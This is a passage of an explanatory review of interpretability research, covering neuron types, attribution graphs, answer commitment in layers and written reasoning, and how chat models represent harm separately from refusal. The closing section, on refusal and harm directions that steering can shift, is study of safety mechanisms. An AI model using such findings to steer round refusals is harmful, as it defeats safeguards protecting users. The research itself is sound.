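Researchers can identify two kinds of neuron from the skew and the kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens stand out. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew because they raise the scores of a small group of tokens and leave most others almost unchanged. One raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, and one of them lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. A third kind, partition neurons, divides the vocabulary in two. One raises the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the scores of those that don't.

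In five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became increasingly common after about the middle of the network, and the number of suppression neurons rose sharply near the very end. GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, which might have produced this pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models and found largely the same result. Lad and colleagues used these increases as evidence for the last two of their four stages. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) found that such neurons also tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

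Suppression neurons are active far more often when the actual next token is one they suppress. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when such a token is plausible but not certain, and that they act together with prediction neurons to produce a better-calibrated probability rather than to rule tokens out. If so, the rise in suppression neurons would mark a final adjustment of a prediction the network has already formed.

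The same study found neurons that respond to a particular word or part of a word, mostly in the first two layers of GPT-2. Neurons that respond to the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. But neurons for grammatical properties, such as plurals and negation, weren't concentrated at any depth. All these groups come from the neurons that behaved most consistently across the five models. In one of the models, those were only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons.

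Classifying neurons by their weights has a drawback in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times. The weights don't change between passes, so a neuron gets the same label each time, even if its role changes. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore treats this measure as secondary. In most of the looped models it examined, prediction and suppression neurons were mainly in the final layers, which run only once. This fits the idea that producing a specific word is separate from the processing that the loop repeats.

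### Input, abstract and output features in Claude

Counting features by layer doesn't show how they work together on a particular prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs for this purpose at Anthropic. They replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph connects the features that are active on the prompt. An edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

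$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the activation of *s*, and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the amount that one unit of this activation adds to the input of *t*. The calculation keeps attention patterns fixed at their values in the original run.

Ameisen and colleagues describe two kinds of feature that are easy to label. Input features activate on particular tokens and are common in early layers. Output features, which get labels such as "say Austin", promote particular tokens and are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are usually more abstract, and labelling them may require examining the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote and the other features they connect to.

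*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both paths lead to "say Austin". The Texas features represent neither a word in the prompt nor the answer, and replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This change in the answer is stronger evidence for an intermediate step than the features' labels alone.

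However, some connections skip steps. Features for "Dallas" also connect directly to those for "Austin", and the Texas features both activate "say Austin" and promote the answer directly. In arithmetic prompts, first-layer features for the equals sign can directly promote simple numbers as the output. Features of all three kinds can therefore contribute to the same prediction by different routes.

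The graphs also leave a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they show what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For instance, when Claude gives the opposite of "small", an important interaction between the features for opposites and large size seems to work by changing where attention heads attend.

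### What both scores miss

Arad and colleagues suggest that features with low input and output scores may play intermediate roles, as the Texas features do. But a feature can also score low on both because its list of tokens describes it poorly. If the logit lens returns 20 unrelated words, neither score is likely to be high, regardless of what activates the feature or how strongly it affects the model.

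Arad and colleagues answered this objection by pointing to the high input scores in layers 0 and 1, which would be impossible if the lens failed there. That answer works for Gemma because it uses the same table for embedding and unembedding. In a model with separate tables, the logit lens can miss input words, so a feature that perfectly detected "primary" could have an input score of zero. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models, so their results don't establish that the same depths would appear in other models.

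Another problem is that the input score misses the trigger when a feature promotes only other words. A feature that responds to "tourism" but has only resort names on its list gets an input score of zero, although its trigger is clear. The output score also misses some effects, because it counts only tokens on the feature's list. Amplifying the "primary" feature reliably produces "school" through later layers, yet the feature's output score is almost zero.

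The output score also measures effects only on the next token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" become active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and strengthened one for "green" instead. This changed the last word of the second line, but only when they intervened at the line break. In another test, strengthening a planned word's feature there made the model end the line with that word in 70% of 25 poems. The effect comes several tokens later, so a score based on the next token could miss it. The "green" feature might even get a high input score, since it is also active on the word "green" in ordinary text. The Jacobian lens, which includes effects on later tokens, would be a better source for the list.

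Some features affect the output mainly through other features. In an 18-layer model asked to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", features for "Analytics" contribute to the answer, "DAG", mostly by activating groups of features such as "say _A" and "say DA_" from layer 13 onwards. Amplifying an "Analytics" feature on the prompt "In my experience," may do very little, because that prompt doesn't call for an acronym.

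Other components affect the output without favouring any word. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 that write large vectors almost at right angles to the unembedding. Such a vector adds little to any token's score, but it makes the residual stream longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If the neuron doubles the length of the stream, the scores fall to 2 and 1 and the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, so the model is less confident but ranks the tokens in the same order. This effect would show up in the change in token confidence but be almost invisible to a measure based on the logit lens.

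A feature's role can also depend on the prompt. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude activates features for adding 4 and 5. These directly promote "9", which would be correct if the calculation ended there. The prompt also activates features for a calculation with further steps, and the two sets of features together lead to the correct answer, 27. The addition features therefore both promote a final answer and supply an intermediate result. An investigator who measured them only on a neutral prompt could miss both roles.

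## When an answer becomes fixed

Claude's addition features for "9" promote one answer before the model reaches a different one. Because a model's preferred answer can change several times like this, investigators look for commitment, the point after which it no longer changes. In a model that answers immediately, this point is a layer. A model that first writes out its reasoning runs through all its layers again for every token, so its commitment point is both a position in the text and a layer.

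### The hard decision layer

Multiple-choice questions make commitment easy to measure, because the investigator has to follow only a few tokens. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal call the layer where the eventual answer rises most among the options the hard decision layer. They looked for it in four instruction-tuned models, using 100 questions from each of four datasets and averaging the rank of the answer's letter under the logit lens. Their formula for it is

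$$\ell_{\mathrm{HDL}} = \arg\max_{l}\big[\overline{\mathrm{rank}}_l - \overline{\mathrm{rank}}_{l-1}\big]$$

The printed formula has the wrong sign. First place is rank 1, so an improvement makes the bracket negative, and the formula picks the layer where the eventual answer's rank worsened most. The paper's text and results describe the largest decrease in rank number, which requires swapping the two terms.

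The table gives the lens's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Every model has a layer with the largest rise, even if the change is gradual, so the last column shows how sharp the rise was. In Qwen, for example, the answer rose from rank 2.42 to 1.01, which was 99% of the way to rank 1 (1.41 of 1.42 places).

| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy | Share of the climb to rank 1, over four datasets |
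|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 94–99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 44–69% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 54–68% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 34–60% |

If the climb were steady, each of these layers would cover roughly a tenth of the remaining distance. All four models clearly exceed that, but only Qwen comes close to a complete switch. After layer 25, its eventual answer ranked first for 99 of the 100 CommonsenseQA questions.

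On QASC, a dataset that requires combining facts, the mean and spread of the ranks imply that Llama's eventual answer was not yet ranked first after layer 18 for about 35 of the 100 questions. Accuracy then rose from 0.59 to 0.74, so at least 15 questions went from a wrong answer to the right one after layer 18, where the answer was supposedly already fixed.

Llama's decision layer moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Granite's also moved on that set, by one layer. Llama's final accuracy there was only 0.32, compared with 0.25 for guessing, so there may have been little real decision to locate at any layer.

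Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama on 8,000 to 10,000 further questions per dataset. The layer stayed the same in every case except Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved back to 18. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't affect the layer. However, Llama's gains from the training did not always appear there. On CommonsenseQA, its final accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.86, while its accuracy after layer 18 fell from 0.63 to 0.60. The pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. These differences are small for samples of 100, but they suggest that later layers do more than pass on a choice already made.

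The larger models switched at a smaller relative depth, with values ranging from 0.56 in Llama to 0.80 in Granite. Four models from four developers are too few to show that size caused the difference.

### Choosing an option and writing its letter

The jump may mark the layer where the model writes the letter of its answer, rather than the layer where it chooses between the options. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal numbered the QASC options 1 to 4, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.73 at layer 25 and ended at 0.75, much as it did with letters. With Roman numerals, accuracy reached only 0.57 at layer 25 but ended at 0.77. The questions and options were the same, so the labels should have made little difference if layer 25 chose between the options by their content.

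In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used a task that requires almost nothing except labelling. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. They ran each question twice, with the correct colour first at "A" and then at "B". Then they copied the vector at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, this changed the answer from "A" to "B" only when the vector came from layer 24 or later. The letter's score under the logit lens rose most at layers 26 and 29, so the vector determined the letter about two layers before the lens clearly showed it.

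Layer 24 also had the main effect on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most plausible continuation of a text. A layer that has the same effect on trivial and demanding questions is more likely to be attaching the label than working out the answer. This would also explain why Qwen3-4B's jump stayed at layer 25 on all four datasets, a consistency that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves attribute to the multiple-choice format.

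Unfamiliar labels make the labelling step visible. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and a small Qwen model sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the labels in the prompt only in late layers. A lens that tracked only the labels in the prompt would have placed the decision at too late a layer.

If the letter comes last, the choice of content must happen somewhere else, and it may happen at an earlier token. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to identify the winning option in school science questions. They read the models at the line breaks after the last option and at the words "Answer: (" that follow. Afterwards they shuffled the letters without moving the options, and tested the same probes again:

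| Where the probe reads | Position of the winning option | Its new letter |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks after the last option | Readable in the middle layers | Not readable at any layer |
| "Answer: (" | No longer readable near the answer | Readable in late layers, almost perfectly |

The models therefore seem to select an option as soon as they have read the list, and to look up its letter a few tokens later. Activation patching along the probes' directions also supports this. However, the study doesn't distinguish the correct option from the one the model picks, so the early signal could represent which option is correct rather than which one the model will choose. But if Wong and colleagues are right, a lens at the last position can't find the choice at any depth, because the model made it at another position.

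### From frequent words to a set of options

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used a tuned lens to examine which tokens four models rank highest in their first layers as they continue passages from Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of this text. In Pythia-6.9B, they accounted for more than 75% of the top guesses at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of these early guesses, and almost all of the early guesses outside the 100 most frequent tokens.

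The researchers describe this as guessing and then refining. To check whether the lens's training caused the early guesses of frequent words, they trained another lens with "the" weighted at a thousandth of its normal value. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. The training is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but any good lens should also return frequent words for a vector that contains little information about the next word. The early guesses may therefore mainly show how little the first layers have determined. They do contain some information from the context, since "the" makes up only 4–5% of the text and guessing it every time would be wrong far more than 80% of the time.

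The same study then gave the models tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as exam questions with four options (MMLU) and film reviews to label "positive" or "negative" (SST). Each prompt began with four worked examples. The valid answers usually rose to the top of the lens's list within the first half of the network, but their order kept changing in the remaining layers. On the exam questions, the top-ranked letter kept changing, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On the reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

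To confirm the two phases without a lens, the researchers used activation patching between tasks:

1. Run the model on a film review and save the vector at the position where the answer comes next.
2. Run it on an exam question and replace the vector at the same layer with the saved one.
3. Record whether the model answers with a letter, with "positive" or "negative", or with something else.

When they replaced the vector in an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered the exam question with a letter. When they replaced it after the transition, the model answered "positive" or "negative" instead. They used the tuned lens to predict the depth of this change, taking the first layer where the lens's top tokens were exactly the valid answers. This worked well in three of the four models but failed in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" ranked highly on the reviews although it was not an option, and a lower-case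 letter sometimes ranked highly on the exam questions.

The patching is good causal evidence that a model determines the kind of answer before the last layers. It is weaker evidence that the later layers compare the options, because the researchers counted only whether the answer was a sentiment word. They would have got the same result if the saved vector already contained the model's final judgement of the review. Swapping vectors between a favourable and an unfavourable review would distinguish the two explanations. Wiegreffe and colleagues made a similar swap for letters and found that one to three layers determined the letter, which makes a long comparison at the last position unlikely.

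### Easy words and later parts of an answer

The depth at which a prediction appears also depends on the word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first became the tuned lens's top prediction at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives at about layer 20. At layer 10, the lens's top prediction was almost twice as likely to match the model's final prediction for function words and punctuation as for content words.

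*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* takes this as a sign that models use fewer layers for easier predictions. Some of the difference would arise even if they didn't. If the lens returns "the" in the early layers for almost any text, it will be right early whenever the final prediction is "the". The researchers also measured when the predicted word reached first place for the last time, and the order of the word types was similar. This measure doesn't rule out the same effect, because an early guess that is right by chance can stay in first place through the final layer.

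Answers of several tokens are more informative. The study asked for facts, for example the place where the Statue of Liberty stands, and kept the cases that the models got right. These are the average layers at which each token of the answer first led the list in Pythia-6.9B:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 15 | | |
| Three tokens, such as "New York City" | 27 | 20 | 12 |

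Later tokens in an answer appeared at earlier layers, because the preceding tokens had already narrowed down the answer. After "New York", the model needs little further processing to produce "City", so the layer where "City" becomes the top prediction gives almost no information about when the model settled on New York. The model did that in an earlier pass through the network, and the later passes received the result as text. When the models recalled a wrong fact, the first token of a multi-token answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer, but second tokens still appeared at earlier layers than first tokens.

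### Commitment in written reasoning

Models that reason in writing may produce hundreds of tokens between the question and the answer, so an investigator has to ask at which token the answer becomes fixed. If the model always picks the most likely token, letting it continue from each point and noting its answer doesn't help, because it will reproduce the rest of the same text.

Zhang and colleagues, in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, use the model's probabilities instead. For a yes-or-no question, let *S<sub>t</sub>*(yes) be the logarithm of the total probability that the model, after writing *t* tokens, gives to the accepted wordings of "yes". The preference at that point is

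$$\delta_t = S_t(\mathrm{yes}) - S_t(\mathrm{no}), \qquad P_t(\mathrm{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta_t}}$$

Here *P<sub>t</sub>*(yes) is the probability of "yes" if "yes" and "no" are the only possibilities. Let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the answer that δ<sub>*t*</sub> favours, *a*\* the one the model eventually gives, and τ<sub>onset</sub> the token at which the answer becomes visible in the text. The commitment time is then

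$$\tau_{\mathrm{commit}} = \min\{t < \tau_{\mathrm{onset}} : a_t = a^*,\ |\delta_t| \ge \gamma,\ a_s = a^* \text{ for all } t \le s < \tau_{\mathrm{onset}}\}$$

The main experiments set γ to 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The lead is the number of tokens between commitment and onset. Suppose that a model writes "yes" as its ninth token, after these preferences:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
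|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | −3 | 1 | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4 | 5 |

The answer becomes fixed at token 6, where the lead is 3. The lead also passes the threshold of 2 at token 3, but the preference reverses at token 4. At token 5, the lead has the right sign but is below 2.

Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct add four numbers using a five-line template that ended with a verdict on whether the total was even. The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens across three versions of this task, and 31 tokens in a fourth task that asked whether one sum was larger than another. When they reran the tasks with stricter templates, the lead fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens for the even-or-odd tasks and 13.7 for the comparison. The fourth line of the original template already states whether the total is even or odd, so a lead of a few tokens may mean only that the model had just written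 the answer in other words.

The definition also needs the finished text, because only then is it clear that the preference will not reverse again. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that uses only the text so far and stops once δ is at least 2 in either direction and has kept the same sign over the last three available tokens. In the even-or-odd tasks, the rule stopped almost immediately, when the model strongly favoured one verdict but had not yet added anything up. That verdict matched the model's eventual answer in only 51–52% of cases, about chance. In the comparison task, the match rate was 95%, perhaps because a model can often judge roughly which of two sums is larger before calculating them.

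Rules tuned on other examples did far better in the stricter rerun, at 89.5–100%. All of them also required the model to have completed a set share of the text, at least 65% in the three even-or-odd tasks. A strong preference midway through a text is therefore not enough to show that a model has committed to an answer.

### How long a preference takes to settle

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed decisions through much longer reasoning. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to find its way through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. It wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning before each move left, right, up or down. The researchers cut the reasoning off at up to 80 points per decision and made the model choose a move immediately at each one. They counted the model as committed from the first point after which its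 preferred move never changed.

Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred move changed 6.0 times on average before commitment. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, with 524 tokens left. The definition always yields a commitment point because every sequence has a last change, just as some layer always has the largest jump. But if six changes were scattered at random, the last would come 86% of the way through on average (6/7). This comparison is rough because some decisions had far fewer than six changes, but it suggests that preferences settle early.

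The written reasoning can still matter when the model settles early. The model committed to only 37.0% of its decisions before the text first mentioned a direction as a possible move. In the rest, it began discussing moves while its preference could still change. The preference also settled gradually. The chance that it would differ at the next test point fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference had an 8.9% chance of changing at least once more.

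*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a sharper change in three families of reasoning models on four benchmarks. The probability of the final answer often became fixed within a single reasoning step, and in some settings up to 87% of the tokens came after that step. Before it, the models were often moderately confident in a different answer. Shortening the reasoning or altering its numbers showed that the earlier steps influence the answer. The point at which the answer became fixed depended more on the model family than on task difficulty, which may be one reason why the change looked different in the grid world.

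Commitment describes what happens when nobody interferes, and a committed answer can still change if someone alters the text. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the reasoning to claim that the model's second choice was the correct move. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, the model switched every time. When the probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. Adding a neutral sentence instead changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

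Changing the activations had much less effect than adding a sentence. The researchers changed them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could detect how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random direction did. Replacing the whole residual stream at these tokens succeeded in 20.8% of cases at the best layer tested. One likely reason is that later computation can still use the original text at every other position and layer, while an added sentence is available to all layers from the start.

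### The belief-action gap

The grid world also makes it possible to separate recognition from choice, since the correct description of each position is known. Okcu and colleagues use the term "belief-action gap" for a specific quantity. They trained probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its location, the key and the door, and fitted a value *g* for each state of the grid to the model's own moves. If *q* is the estimated belief and *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows from move *a* in state *s*, the gap for the chosen move *a* is

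$$R = \max_{a'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

In a constructed example, going up has an expected value of 3.95 and going right has 2.47, so a model that goes right has a gap of 1.48. The gap is zero if the move is the best one given the estimated belief, even if that belief is wrong.

Reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its decoded beliefs about location, reducing the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. But those beliefs became less precise. On states that the probes had not seen in training, the probes found the exact cell in 34.8% of cases before the reasoning and 13.1% after it.

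This result depends on a weak model of the values. The model was fitted separately before and after the reasoning, and it predicted 29.2% of the network's moves in new states before and 45.2% after. Guessing among the four moves would get 25%. Because the model is fitted to the network's own moves, a better fit tends to reduce the gap even if the network has not become more consistent.

Direct questions about the grid give evidence that doesn't rely on this fit. The researchers asked the model at successive points whether the neighbouring cells were walls, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes coincided with any of the six answers switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three decisions, the model correctly reported that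 a wall blocked the way but still moved into it. The model had recognised its surroundings, and its choice of move changed for other reasons. However, the model answered the questions in separate runs, so its answers may include information that it didn't use when it chose the move.

### Late layers at every step

Applying a lens after each reasoning step can measure depth and position in the text together. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. They counted a model as committed when the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied mostly with the task. It was 91% for one Llama model on formal logic and 4% for a Qwen model on a planning task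 called ProsQA.

The most common mismatch, at 58.0% of the total, was a step during which the probability hardly changed. Li and colleagues regard most of these steps as text written after the answer was fixed. As support, they show that the answer never changed during 1,704 such steps, but they had selected the steps for the lack of change, so the definition nearly guarantees this result. Replacing the text of such steps with text from elsewhere was a better test. Final accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, less than when the text of neighbouring or random steps was replaced.

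Within each pass through the network, the answer appeared late. Its probability was near chance in the early layers, rose through the middle layers, and often increased sharply near the end. The answer could still have been fixed many steps earlier, because every pass starts from the embedding of the latest token and the model has to bring the answer to the output again each time.

To check that the answer signal affects the output, Li and colleagues used direction ablation. They took the unembedding direction of the answer token, scaled to length 1, and subtracted a multiple of it from the residual stream:

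$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

With α = 1, this removes the component along *d*, and larger values reverse it. If the component is 2, then α = 3 turns it into −4 and α = 10 turns it into −18. Li and colleagues tried α values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. The table shows how often the final answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, and the R1 models are Qwen models trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

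| Model and task | Depth 0.50 | Depth 0.75 | Depth 0.86 | Depth 0.93 or 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 7% | 7% | 23% | 18% |
| R1 7B, ProsQA | 38% | 25% | 27% | 35% |
| R1 32B, MATH-500 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| R1 32B, ProsQA | 10% | 25% | 55% | 30% |

These figures probably overstate the role of the answer direction, because some of the strongest interventions made the model repeat fragments of a word until it reached its output limit. Each figure for the 32B model is also based on only 20 problems. Even so, the largest effect was at depth 0.50 on one task and 0.86 on another in the same model.

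To locate a decision in a model that writes out its reasoning, an investigator therefore needs to know the token at which the preference settled as well as the layer. In the grid world, half of the moves were stable by about the middle of the reasoning. Changing the activations at the final token, at any layer, would come hundreds of tokens after most of these choices.

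## Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. The model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then begin its reply with a refusal. Researchers have measured these two steps separately in more detail than for most other behaviours. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) attributed refusal to one direction in the residual stream. In six Qwen and Yi models, this direction came from a relative depth of 0.53 to 0.78. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm along a different direction, although researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction represented harm itself.

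### Harm at one token, refusal at a later one

Zhao and colleagues compared two positions in the prompt. One is the last token of the user's instruction. The other is the last token before the reply, which follows the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. Attention can reach the whole instruction from both. At each position, they checked whether the two mixed groups of their two-by-two design lay closer to the average for refused harmful prompts or for answered harmless ones:

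| Prompt | At the end of the instruction, closer to | Just before the reply, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | Refused harmful prompts | Answered harmless prompts |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Answered harmless prompts | Refused harmful prompts |

Within a few tokens, the prompts go from being grouped by harmfulness to being grouped by the model's response. Among the neighbouring positions tested, prompts were grouped by harmfulness only at the last token of the instruction.

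One way of collecting harmful prompts that a model answers seems to have gone wrong. In one run, Zhao and colleagues left out the markers that follow the instruction, which makes refusals less common, and labelled prompts by how the model then behaved. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this run on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that replies became incoherent rather than compliant. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful prompts counted as answered rose from 39 to 226 without a rise in real compliance. Their own experiments avoid the problem by comparing models with each other, and still support a difference between the two positions.

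Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. However, adding either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone can't show that the two do different things. They therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

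The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because a direction that only triggered refusal words would not produce it. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction might promote negative words rather than trigger a decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues accepted this possibility when a reader raised it.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the result to GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, where the similarity between the two directions was 0.16. In a similar test of judgement, steering along the harm direction reversed 33% of the replies from Qwen2.5-14B. It also seemed to reverse 23% of those from Llama-3.1-8B, but it reversed none in a rerun with a fixed steering strength and a random direction as a control. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

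How far the two directions differ also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that they were most alike near layer 12 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and least alike between layers 20 and 28. Both directions came from the same harmful and harmless prompts, read at different positions, so some of the difference could reflect position rather than meaning. But position alone wouldn't produce the pattern they found at layer 27 when they also extracted both directions from the model's replies. The harm directions from prompts and replies resembled each other, as did the two refusal directions, while harm and refusal were nearly at right angles.

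### Which components recognise harm and which write the refusal

Weng and colleagues looked for the components that produce the two signals. They studied 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consists of a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, which developers made by training the base model further (post-training). The prompts were 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones with closely matched sentence structures. In the instruction-tuned models, they took all measurements at the position just before the reply.

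The harmfulness probe is a logistic regression on the vector that a single attention block or MLP adds to the residual stream. Its score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A high AUC shows that the added vector contains information about harm, but the residual stream may have contained the same information already. Weng and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the stream before and after each addition, and calculated the gain:

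$$\delta_l = \mathrm{AUC}[h_{\mathrm{after}}] - \mathrm{AUC}[h_{\mathrm{before}}]$$

The refusal evidence score uses the logit lens. If *z<sub>v</sub>*(*h*) is the lens's score for token *v*, *R* is a set of eight refusal tokens such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "unable", and *C* is a set of eight compliance tokens such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step", then

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \ln\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \ln\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(h)}$$

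The softmax divides every token by the same total, so this is the logarithm of the probability of the refusal tokens divided by that of the compliance tokens. The refusal writing score is the change that one block makes, and its gap between harmful and harmless prompts shows whether the block responds to harm:

$$\mathrm{RWS}_l = \mathrm{RES}(h_{\mathrm{after}}) - \mathrm{RES}(h_{\mathrm{before}}), \qquad \Delta\mathrm{RWS}_l = \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{l,\,\mathrm{harmful}} - \overline{\mathrm{RWS}}_{l,\,\mathrm{harmless}}$$

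For example, suppose that the total probability of the refusal tokens is 0.1 before an MLP and 0.6 after it, while that of the compliance tokens falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The refusal evidence rises from ln 0.25 to ln 3, so the MLP's writing score is about 2.5. If its score on harmless prompts is 0.5, the gap is 2.0.

In all 36 models, attention outputs had a higher AUC than MLP outputs when averaged over layers, and the difference was largest in the early layers. Early attention also made harm easier to read from the residual stream, while MLPs left it about as readable or slightly less so.

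The design of a transformer makes part of this result inevitable. The token just before the reply is the same marker for every prompt, so its embedding contains nothing about the request. Only attention can bring information about the request to this position, and MLPs there can't contribute to recognition until it does. But the architecture doesn't explain why the gain comes so early, or why MLPs add so little to it later.

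The order was reversed for refusal, with MLPs showing a larger writing gap than attention, summed over layers, in all 18 instruction-tuned models. The largest contributions came near the end of the network.

Each block's writing score measures the change from the state the previous block left, so the scores add up to the total change in refusal evidence from the embedding to the last layer. Harmful and harmless prompts start with equal refusal evidence at the shared marker, so the gaps between their scores add up to the final difference between them. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs contributed 16.73 and attention −1.94, for a final difference of 14.79. This split may overstate the MLPs' contribution, because the logit lens doesn't detect what attention writes until a later MLP makes it readable.

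### What post-training changes

Post-training increased net MLP writing towards refusal tokens in all 18 pairs and net attention writing in 12. Weng and colleagues checked whether this was specific to refusal by repeating the measurement with 16 random sets of tokens. MLPs wrote 1.10 times as strongly towards the refusal tokens as towards the random ones before post-training, and 4.20 times as strongly afterwards. The MLPs' effects also cancelled each other less. In base models, reductions in refusal evidence cancelled 78% of the increases, compared with 32% after post-training.

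Recognition did not improve in the same way. Probes could already detect harm in the base models, and their average AUC did not rise systematically. An exploratory forum post, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, also found that directions extracted late in pretraining steer the instruction-tuned model modestly, while those extracted after post-training steer it much more effectively.

Being able to read harmfulness from a base model's activations may not mean much, because harmful requests often contain words that signal harm. On ordinary test prompts, Mishra and colleagues found that a classifier using only counts of words and word pairs separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. Weng and colleagues used matched sentence structures, which should reduce this problem, but a harmful request still differs from its harmless counterpart by at least a few words.

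Post-training also seemed to move refusal writing later. The last quarter of the layers contributed a median of 23.01% of the positive MLP writing in base models, about what an even spread would give, and 63.86% in instruction-tuned ones. In this comparison, however, the instruction-tuned models received their usual chat markers and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues therefore gave both models in six pairs exactly the same plain text:

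| Model | Net MLP writing, base | Net MLP writing, tuned | Share in last quarter, base | Share in last quarter, tuned |
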